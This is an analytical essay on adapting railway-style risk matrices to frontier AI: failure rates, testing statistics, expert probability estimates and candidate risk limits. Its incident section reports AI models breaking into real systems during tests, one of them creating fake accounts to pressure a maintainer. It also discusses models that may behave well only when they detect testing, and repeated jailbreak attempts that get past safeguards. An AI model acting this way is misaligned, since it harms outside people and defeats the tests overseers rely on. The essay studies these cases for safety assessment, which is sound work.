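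Pass rates don't give a likelihood either, because test designers choose how often each kind of request appears. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by their frequency in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answered 2.2% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and 4.9% of its requests for hateful or toxic content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. The model would therefore answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a hateful or toxic one about once in 15,000. The second rate is about six times the first, although the failure rates differ only by a factor of about two (own calculations).

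This gives a usable frequency for common and mostly mild harms. A service with 100 million queries a day would give about 1,100 answers to self-harm requests daily (own calculation), although this doesn't estimate how many of them injured anyone. The method doesn't work for rare and deliberate misuse, because hardly anyone in a collection of ordinary conversations is trying to build a weapon, and someone who is won't stop after one refusal.

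### Failures without a rate

Railway engineers demonstrate that they have met target failure rates only for random hardware faults, because EN 50129, the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, holds that quantitative methods cannot assess systematic failures. For software, Jovicic explains, the target is used only to select a safety integrity level (SIL), which determines the methods for specifying, designing, checking and testing the program. The figure in the matrix therefore determines how carefully programmers should work and is not a prediction of how often their program will fail.

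Frontier developers would need something similar, because almost everything that could go wrong with a trained model is systematic. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the levels developers already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, could be a counterpart to SILs, and they would like industry standards for them. But these levels depend on what a model can do, which mostly affects severity. To replace the likelihood axis, a level would have to specify training and checking methods shown to make dangerous behaviour rarer. Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI developers for relying on tests of the finished model. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step.

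Misuse is a further difficulty, and railway analysts have mostly set it aside. The ATO-RISK project on driverless trains excluded sabotage, such as deliberately placing obstacles on the track. An AI developer could hardly exclude misuse, since several of the worst outcomes on the severity scale result from it.

The likelihood of harm from misuse depends on how many people attempt it each year, whether the model gives them help they couldn't get elsewhere, and whether they manage the remaining steps. None of these is a stable failure rate, because more people may try as models improve, and attackers learn from refusals. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests. Someone who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (own calculation), and once they publish the wording that worked, anyone else can succeed on the first attempt.

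The likelihood axis can hold two kinds of entry. For accidents in ordinary use, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, developers can count events and divide them by hours or tasks. For deliberate misuse and for behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances, they can only judge the probability over a stated period, such as "a 0.1% to 1% chance per year that someone uses this model to kill more than 100,000 people". Each judgement also has to state who has access to the model and which safeguards are in place. The matrix should mark which entries are counts and which are judgements, or readers will give them the same weight.

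### Neural networks on driverless trains

Braband argues that a neural network's safety target comes from the accident to be prevented, so the difficulty of checking the network does not justify relaxing the target. Someone still has to show that the network meets it.

From January 2022 to March 2025, sixteen partners led by Siemens in the German project safe.trAIn developed an AI system to detect people and large objects on the track ahead of a driverless regional train, along with a method for proving the system safe. The overall target, according to safe.trAIn (2025), a conference presentation, was to be "overall as good as driver".

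*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes how the team set a numerical limit on missed obstacles. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so failures per operating hour would be a poor measure of the detector. The team instead used the probability of failure on demand, the share of real obstacles that the system misses. Safety experts set the limit at 1% using event trees, which follow a failure through its possible consequences. They equated this limit with SIL 2 and found that it agreed with ATO-RISK. If each train met one obstacle a year, a system at the limit would miss one obstacle per 100 years of service, or about 10⁻⁶ an hour, the highest rate SIL 2 allows. A fleet of 1,000 trains would miss ten a year (own calculation).

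Failure on demand is also a suitable measure for AI safeguards. A filter that should block requests for help with weapons is idle most of the time, so it should be judged by how often it fails when someone makes such a request. Unlike the fallen trees that a railway detector must catch, people can look for weaknesses in the filter.

Demonstrating the 1% was much harder than deriving it. The team identified 22 ways in which AI could undermine safety, such as inaccurate labels in the training data, and assembled 20 metrics to check for them. It tested the AI with real recordings of dummies on a railway site in Berlin and with computer-generated scenes. Meller and colleagues consider it unrealistic to explain the system's behaviour from end to end, and write that the safety argument has to use relative rather than absolute evidence.

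Röhrig's (2025) independent assessment for the testing company TÜV Rheinland, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, found that the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. A second independent assessment, TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, adds that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. Both assessors thought the general approach could work if developers carried it out more thoroughly. Meller and colleagues are more positive, describing the technical concepts as successfully validated in realistic scenarios, but they were reporting on their own product.

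Röhrig's account of why the proof fell short matters more for frontier AI than one prototype's disappointing performance. In conventional software, engineers can prevent many systematic faults through careful design or find them by analysis. Faults in a trained network come to light only in tests, which never cover every situation. Even the error rate measured in tests may not hold in service, because the tests were few and nobody knew how representative they were. The team also had to add a section, nicknamed "section 2½", to the safety case for dangerous faults that testers had found but developers could not correct. Retraining a network to remove one fault can introduce others.

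The project did not use Braband's Risk Score Matrix. Röhrig found its barriers extremely difficult to transfer to machine learning, especially the credit given for periodic tests. Such tests detect components that have worn out since the last inspection, but a trained network has its faults from the start.

EN 50716, the current European standard for railway software, advises against AI at every safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer who uses it anyway must justify the decision for the particular case, and Röhrig knows of no package of measures that would earn a given SIL. Independent assessment therefore depends less on checking conformity with rules and more on the assessor's expertise. Röhrig's observations come from a project with a single function, a defined environment and a target of one miss in a hundred, whereas a general-purpose model has no comparable limits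 on what people may ask it to do.

### How much testing a rate needs

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours of testing is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. If the tester sees a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test has to run more than 50% longer to demonstrate the same rate.

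The same rule applies to failures on demand. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, safe.trAIn would have needed about 300 representative encounters without a miss. A train that encounters one obstacle a year would need about 300 years of service to reach that number (own calculation), which explains why the project used dummies and simulations and why their realism mattered so much.

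Testing seems quicker for AI, because a developer can run a million copies of a model at once. Together they would accumulate 3 × 10⁹ hours in 125 days. For a target of 10⁻⁷, 30 hours would be enough (own calculations). No railway supplier could test signalling equipment on that scale.

The shortcut wrongly assumes that each copy is an independent trial. A million relays wear out at different times because each has its own small defects and history, but copies of a model share the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. If a certain kind of request triggers a dangerous response and nobody makes that request during the test, every copy passes. Running more copies through the same situations mostly repeats the same trial.

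Even slight dependence between copies makes the test take much longer. When survey respondents resemble one another, statisticians correct for it by dividing the sample size m by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two members. With a million copies and a correlation of only 0.001, the test provides about as much information as 1,000 independent copies would, and the 125 days become about 340 years (own calculation). The formula is only a rough guide for such rare events, and nobody knows the true correlation. Varying the tasks would reduce the correlation, so testers gain more from a wider range of situations than from more copies.

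Some flaws will not show up in testing, however long it runs. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Such a model would pass the same tests as a well-behaved one, so 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure would not change the 1% estimate. To lower it, the developer would need other evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings or results from tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

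Copies that share a flaw may also fail together. If a million copies each fail an average of 10⁻⁹ times per hour, independent failures would total nearly nine a year. If all the copies failed at the same moment, the same average would mean a million simultaneous failures about once every 114,000 years (own calculation). That event belongs in different severity and likelihood classes from a single failure, so an AI matrix should count events across all copies.

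### Asking experts for probabilities

When tests can't supply a likelihood, developers can ask people to estimate it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method engineers developed for spaceflight and nuclear power. In a nuclear plant, analysts trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with further training or new tools. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

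Their assessors therefore start from features of the model, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how these could harm society. They break each scenario into steps, place likelihood and severity in coarse bands such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. The bands avoid false precision, and critics can check the recorded assumptions. But breaking a scenario into steps doesn't make the overall estimate more certain. As calculated earlier, multiplying four independent factors, each known to within a factor of ten, gives a result that is uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, which is wider than the bands.

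*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Among those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. Among others, who were asked only about cases where humans failed to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording alone seems to have changed the answer by a factor of two or more.

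*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and forecasters with good track records debated each other's reasoning for months. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the forecasters. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are about 4 in 10,000 and 5 in 100,000 a year (own calculation). Even after the debate, the two groups would choose neighbouring bins on a scale with steps of ten.

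Narrower questions give estimates that are easier to use in a matrix. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the same institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards. The results cover the severity, the period, the capability and the effect of safeguards, all of which a release decision has to weigh. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (own calculation). But most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, and tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in 2025. If the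 experts misjudged the pace of progress, they may have misjudged its consequences too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the use of extinction estimates altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar past events or by reasoning from a well-tested theory, but that neither exists for extinction through AI, which leaves only personal judgement expressed as a number. A good record on ordinary questions cannot show skill at estimating very rare events either. Even someone who says "0.1%" would need about 3,000 such forecasts to pass without an event before the record supported the figure, by the rule of three (own calculation).

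This is a strong objection to treating 0.38% or 3% as a measurement, and to letting a release depend on which is right. It has less force against the biological estimates, because experts can reason from laboratory work, past outbreaks and known attacks. Developers must also still decide whether to release, and one that refuses to give a probability but releases the model anyway has treated the risk as low enough. The sensible way to use elicited numbers is to enter the whole range, across several bins if necessary, and check whether the verdict is the same in each.

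### The 2026 test incidents

Analysts can also check their likelihood bins against events. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems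 of three companies.

Suppose an analyst had rated such a break-in as "remote", defined as less than once a century for each developer. Four independent incidents at one developer within a year would then have a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. The incidents were probably not independent, since they involved similar tests and the same kind of misconfiguration. But even if they count as a single event, its probability under that rating was at most 1% (own calculation), and other developers reported break-ins as well. The rating would have been wrong, or at least very hard to defend. The incidents don't establish the right bin, because that also requires the number of comparable tests that ended without a break-in.

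A separate case shows how easily an analyst could give too much credit for barriers. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's paper, reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. An analyst who had counted the model's apparent knowledge that such attacks are wrong as a barrier would have had to withdraw that credit.

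Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests, and an analyst would have to find out how much before moving the hazard to a lower-likelihood bin.

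## Candidate anchor points for AI and how far apart they lie

Deciding on a release from a likelihood estimate requires a limit on how likely the harm may be. Railways take that limit from EU law and from equipment that already runs safely. For frontier AI, people have borrowed limits from other industries, proposed new ones, or inferred them from what developers do.

### A refinery engineer's matrix

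*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* borrows from the oil industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, published the essay in December 2025 as the personal view of a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil.

The essay's matrix rounds yearly probabilities to powers of ten and sorts injuries into first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability and death. Most competently run American oil companies treat its red and orange zones as unacceptable. They may tolerate an orange risk while they schedule repairs, but may shut down the plant over a red one. The highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

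The essay then takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome of AI research, with a likelihood of 5–10% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. An ordinary refinery matrix has no cell for that combination, so the essay enlarges the grid. It acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because the estimate covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, and because the comparison ignores AI's benefits.

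According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, only one of the survey's three extinction questions had a time limit, which was 100 years. Without a time limit, the annual risk depends heavily on the period assumed. A 5% risk spread over a century is 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times the refinery level, while the same risk spread over a decade is 50 times the refinery level (own calculation). The choice of average also matters, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the question with a median answer of 5% had a mean of 16.2%.

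The author checks the refinery level against the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash, which is about the same, but the two figures measure different things. The refinery level is the chance that a single hazard kills anybody at the plant, while the car-crash figure is one person's risk from all their driving. In a plant with 500 workers and 50 hazards at the limit, each worker's risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year (own calculation).

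The physicist Arthur Compton's limit is a closer comparison because he set it for extinction itself. He decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in 1,000,000. The MIRI author guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 or 100, and heavy investment in alignment by another factor of 10. The largest combined reduction, 1,000-fold, would lower a 5% risk to 5 in 100,000, which is still about 17 times Compton's limit (own calculation).

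### Limits from other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that regulators mainly set acceptable risk levels by looking at risks people already take, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most copy other industries, which may be why many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year.

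British and Swiss criteria agree much less about accidents that kill many people. For 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency is 10⁻⁶ a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain and 10⁻¹¹ a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The unacceptable levels, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹, are just as far apart.

Other limits use different units. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to MIRI, although crewed launches have failed closer to 1% of the time. American bridge designers aim for a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year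 life, or 3 in a million per year.

### Limits proposed for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, then the limit for extinction should be a yearly probability of one in 100 million to one in a billion.

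This limit is lenient by railway standards, although it sounds strict. If a meltdown kills 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many, yet Russell makes the limit only 10 to 100 times tighter. That implies a risk aversion exponent of 0.15 to 0.3. Even a risk-neutral rule uses an exponent of 1, which would put the limit near 10⁻¹⁴ a year (own calculations).

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs the benefit of AI raising economic growth from 2% to 10% a year against a one-off chance that it kills everyone. The tolerable chance depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (a different number from the exponent above). A planner would accept a 35% chance of extinction at a coefficient of about 1, 4.9% at 2, and 1.9% at 3. If AI also halved the death rate, the last two figures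 would rise to 29% and 26.5%, because lives saved, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as they add up.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a similar model. With AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the tolerable chance is 45% at a coefficient of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. The last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's for the same coefficient, mainly because the value of being alive differs between the two models. Jones sets a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American estimates. In the other model, life has zero value at a minimum level of consumption, and the results at a coefficient of 2 imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption (own calculation). Few people would defend that number, so the 0.001% deserves little weight.

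### What developers appear to accept

Developers offer at most half an anchor point, a severity without a numerical likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI no credit for a quantified risk tolerance because its framework specifies a severity (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but describes the likelihood only as "non-trivial". The MIRI author knows of no major lab that has published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

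Their tolerance therefore has to be inferred from what they say and do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects the best-known estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%. Their companies continue to build more capable models.

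Chief executives who keep developing AI despite such risks don't necessarily find them acceptable. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that every chief executive of a leading AI company wants to stop but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. Suppose a chief executive thinks the probability of extinction is 20% if the company stops and 19% if it continues, because its rivals are less careful. By continuing, the chief executive is trying to lower the risk by one percentage point. However, every rival can believe the same about the others, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop.

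The inference is also weak evidence of anybody else's tolerance. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that a few company and political leaders will probably decide on everyone's behalf, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Their behaviour shows how much risk the world is currently exposed to, but doesn't show that the world has accepted it.

### Putting them on one line

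The table converts the candidate anchor points to yearly frequencies and expected deaths. The conversions (own calculations) assume one space mission a year with a crew of four, an airliner that carries 150 people and flies 3,000 hours a year, and a world population of 8 billion.

| Candidate | Deaths | Level as stated | Frequency per year | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
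| Swiss installations and tunnels | 1,000 | 10⁻¹¹ a year | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Refinery hazard | 1 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Airliner failure | 150 | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| British dangerous goods | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Crewed spaceflight | 4 | 1 in 270 per mission | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.015 |
| Russell | 8 billion | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 8 to 80 |
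| Individual limit, applied to everyone | 8 billion | 10⁻⁶ per person a year | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| Compton | 8 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶, once | none | 24,000, once |
| Jones, coefficient of 2 | 8 billion | 4.9%, once | none | 390 million, once |
| Hubinger's estimate | 8 billion | over 10% in ten years | over 1% | over 80 million |

The individual limit needs the fewest assumptions. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is part of each person's yearly risk of death. An extinction risk of 1% a year is 100 times the level the British nuclear regulator calls unacceptable for a member of the public.

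Some figures can't be converted to a common scale. The bridge designers' target has no death toll, xAI's threshold has no probability, and Amodei's estimate has no period. Amodei's outcome is also broader than extinction, since things could go "really, really badly" without killing everyone. Compton and Jones considered a single decision, so converting their limits to yearly rates requires knowing how many such decisions are made each year. If 30 frontier releases a year each carried exactly Compton's maximum risk, the total would be about 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year (own calculation).

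On a chart with deaths along the bottom and frequency up the side, both in powers of ten, a calibrated matrix would have its anchor points on a line sloping down to the right. The refinery, at the far left at 10⁻⁴, and the airliner, further right and lower, fit that pattern, but crewed spaceflight lies well above both. At 1,000 deaths, the points are five orders of magnitude apart. At the far right, where everybody dies, they range over seven orders of magnitude, from Russell's 10⁻⁹ to Hubinger's 10⁻². Hubinger's is the highest point on the chart, 100 times above the refinery.

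The spread widens further if the industrial limits are extended to extinction. With an exponent of 1, the refinery level becomes about 10⁻¹⁴ a year and the Swiss level about 10⁻¹⁸, the latter 16 orders of magnitude below Hubinger's estimate (own calculation). By comparison, the railway anchors for a single death differed by a factor of 20.

### What the disagreement is about

Differences in units explain little of this spread, but they distort comparisons. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a 10% risk over a century. If the 10% risk falls within a decade, the multiple is ten times larger (own calculation).

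Differences in scope explain more of the gap. The aviation limit covers only one type of failure, just as the EU's railway targets cover single functions, while the estimates for AI cover all developers together. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators replaced three separate limits for rocket launches, of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for debris, toxic gas and blast, with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. A limit for the whole AI field could be divided among developers or releases, but nobody has proposed how.

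People also disagree about facts, such as the value of a year of life in the two economic models. Disagreement about how likely extinction is affects whether AI meets a given limit. It affects the limit itself only when someone infers that limit from a developer's estimate.

The largest remaining disagreement is about values. Russell, Compton and the individual limit all cap the probability of extinction regardless of what humanity would gain. Their caps range from 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, a spread of about three and a half orders of magnitude. Jones accepts more risk in exchange for greater benefits and arrives at several percent. Better data could change Jones's answer, but couldn't settle whether anyone may make that trade on behalf of people who don't want it.

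### A baseline that moves

Many developers avoid absolute limits by judging only a model's marginal risk over a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats "heightened marginal risk" as one reason to include a risk in a safety framework. Judging marginal risk is sensible where the harm existed before AI, as cyberattacks did. Koessler and colleagues say the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

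Problems arise when the baseline is another company's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such comparisons, explicit or implied, in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. Meta's highest threshold applies only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model".

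Suppose a model may add at most 10⁻⁴ a year to the chance of a man-made epidemic. A developer's new model adds 3 × 10⁻⁴ compared with a world without AI, so it fails. A month later, a competitor releases a model that adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Compared with the competitor's model, the first model adds only 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, so it now passes unchanged. If ten successive models each add 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ relative to the one before, they all pass, but together they add nine times the limit (own example).

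The railways' GAMAB rule also judges by comparison, as Williams and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues both note. But a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model joins its competitors on the market. Williams and colleagues point out that risks such as bad health advice grow with the number of users, and that people can combine two models to do more harm than they could with either alone. They also doubt that a company can tell from outside how good a competitor's safeguards are. They find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting one company relax its safety measures because another had caused more deaths.

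The practice has a reasonable basis, because one company's refusal may protect hardly anybody if anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose parameters anyone can download. It prescribes the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. A developer could therefore get lighter scrutiny for the same model by waiting until better closed models are released. The framework warns that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm may follow.

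The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says companies or regulators must first set a stable tolerable level of risk, or small increases could add up to an unacceptable one. A fixed baseline removes this problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline and estimates that world's risks from past incidents. It notes that no such baseline exists for loss of control. All of that risk comes from AI, so marginal and total risk are the same, and only an absolute limit makes sense.

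### Does a refinery's limit bind AI?

The argument implied by MIRI's matrix has four premises (own reconstruction):

1. A refinery may not run a hazard with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person.
2. A death matters as much whichever technology causes it.
3. Society should not tolerate a larger harm more often than a smaller one.
4. AI development has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone.

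It follows that AI development is intolerable at its present level of risk. The third premise requires only that the risk aversion exponent not be negative, so the argument doesn't depend on its exact value.

The fourth premise depends on estimates. The forecasters who put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38% would reject it, because their estimate works out to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, half the refinery level. But an exponent of 0.03 would lower the limit enough to restore the conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun of less than 0.01%. If we take this as 0.01% over the same period, the conclusion would require an exponent of 0.2, still far below the railways' exponent of 1 (own calculations). People who put the probability near zero, or who think no number is meaningful, can still reject the argument.

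One objection to the first premise is that some people consent to the risks they face. Refinery workers know the hazards, get paid and can leave, and astronauts knowingly accept far more danger. A limit for volunteers may not suit everyone else, but most people have never agreed to any risk from AI, so the objection supports a stricter limit. Governments can accept risks for their citizens, as they do when they license a nuclear plant. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* says that public agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine, whereas AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves. A government that set a looser limit for AI after public debate would largely answer the objection.

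Extinction is irreversible, which also favours a stricter limit. Societies tolerate industrial accidents partly because the industry learns from them. After a refinery explodes, engineers find the cause and fix the other refineries, but nobody could do this after extinction. Delaying AI is irreversible too for people who die waiting for a cure, but a society that delays can change its mind the following year.

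A harder objection to answer is that accepted risk levels already reflect what an activity is worth, so a technology worth far more might deserve a looser limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators made this link explicit. The regulators took the ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied it to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because scientific discoveries may never show up in it.

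If AI halved a death rate of 1% a year, as in Jones's example, it would save 40 million lives annually. Each year of delay would then mean as many expected deaths as a 0.5% chance of extinction (own calculation, counting only people alive now). This supports taking some risk, but not immediately. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 10% to 9%, waiting would save twice as many expected lives as it lost. Jones models a choice between using AI and never using it, but notes that delay may be better while the risk can still be lowered.

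The refinery level therefore requires the AI developer to show that the benefits are large enough and that waiting would not secure them at lower risk, but it does not set a numerical limit for AI.

### Which methods still give an answer

Two of the five ways of handling conflicting railway anchors give an answer for AI in at least some cases. Following the strictest anchor would set the limit for extinction at 10⁻⁹ a year. No developer could show that a capable model meets that limit, so the rule would block every release with a credible path to extinction.

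Ranking anchors by authority does not work at the top of the severity scale, because no regulator has set a probability limit for extinction caused by AI. NDTV reports that Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate source of such limits.

Averaging 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻² a year gives a meaningless number, because one is a proposed limit and the other is an employee's estimate of a danger that the employee wants to reduce. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which happens to match Compton's limit (own calculation).

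An undecided band works only if someone first decides which candidate anchor points belong in it. If all of them count, the band runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² a year and covers nearly every estimate. If benefits cannot justify extinction risk and developers' behaviour doesn't count as acceptance, the upper end of the band is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, treating Compton's limit as a yearly one. Hubinger's 1% a year and the forecasters' 5 × 10⁻⁵ are then both intolerable. The verdict on these estimates therefore depends on the dispute about values, which defining a band doesn't resolve.

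Separate matrices help with smaller catastrophes, for which other industries have real limits. Experts surveyed on engineered epidemics estimated that a model as capable as leading virologists would raise the yearly chance of more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 0.4%, even with safeguards. The increase, 10⁻³, is ten times the level that Britain calls unacceptable for accidents with only 1,000 deaths. Scaling the British level up to the world's population and down for the larger toll, with an exponent of 1, gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the increase is still eight times too high (own calculation). On those estimates, such a capability exceeds even the loosest industrial limit for 1,000 deaths, so the difference of five orders of magnitude between the British and Swiss limits doesn't change the result.

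## Hazards that combine

### Adding and splitting hazards

A risk matrix checks hazards one at a time, so a system can pass every check and still be too dangerous as a whole. Suppose a train has 100 functions whose failure could kill several people, and each fails at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, the limit for such accidents. Their combined failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would be 100 times the limit if an analyst entered them as a single hazard (own calculation).

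Splitting one hazard into several applies the same arithmetic in reverse, and can change the verdict without any change to the equipment. A signalling hazard in the top severity class that occurs at 10⁻⁸ per hour is intolerable. If an analyst splits it into ten hazards, one for each kind of junction, each occurs at 10⁻⁹ per hour and passes. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and warns that each part will appear to have a lower risk. Analysts can do this without intending to deceive, because there is no single correct level of detail at which to define a hazard.

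AI hazards are especially easy to split. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. If a developer accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of each combination a year, the chance of at least one such attack could reach 5.6% a year (own calculation).

Braband's standard list of functions helps prevent splitting. It describes functions at the third of up to five levels of detail, so an analyst who has to use it can't turn "monitor switch" into ten entries. But the list doesn't limit the total, which still grows with the numbers of functions and switches.

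Engineers can control the total by setting a target for the whole system and dividing it among the parts. Jovicic does this with the EU design target when several technical systems deliver one function together. If the failure of any part is enough to cause the hazard, the parts' rates must add up to no more than the target. A crossing with a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour could allow 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the track detector, 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the lights and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the controller (own example). The shares need not be equal, so engineers can give the largest share to whichever part is hardest to improve. Jovicic's guide includes two possible divisions for the same Swiss level crossing.

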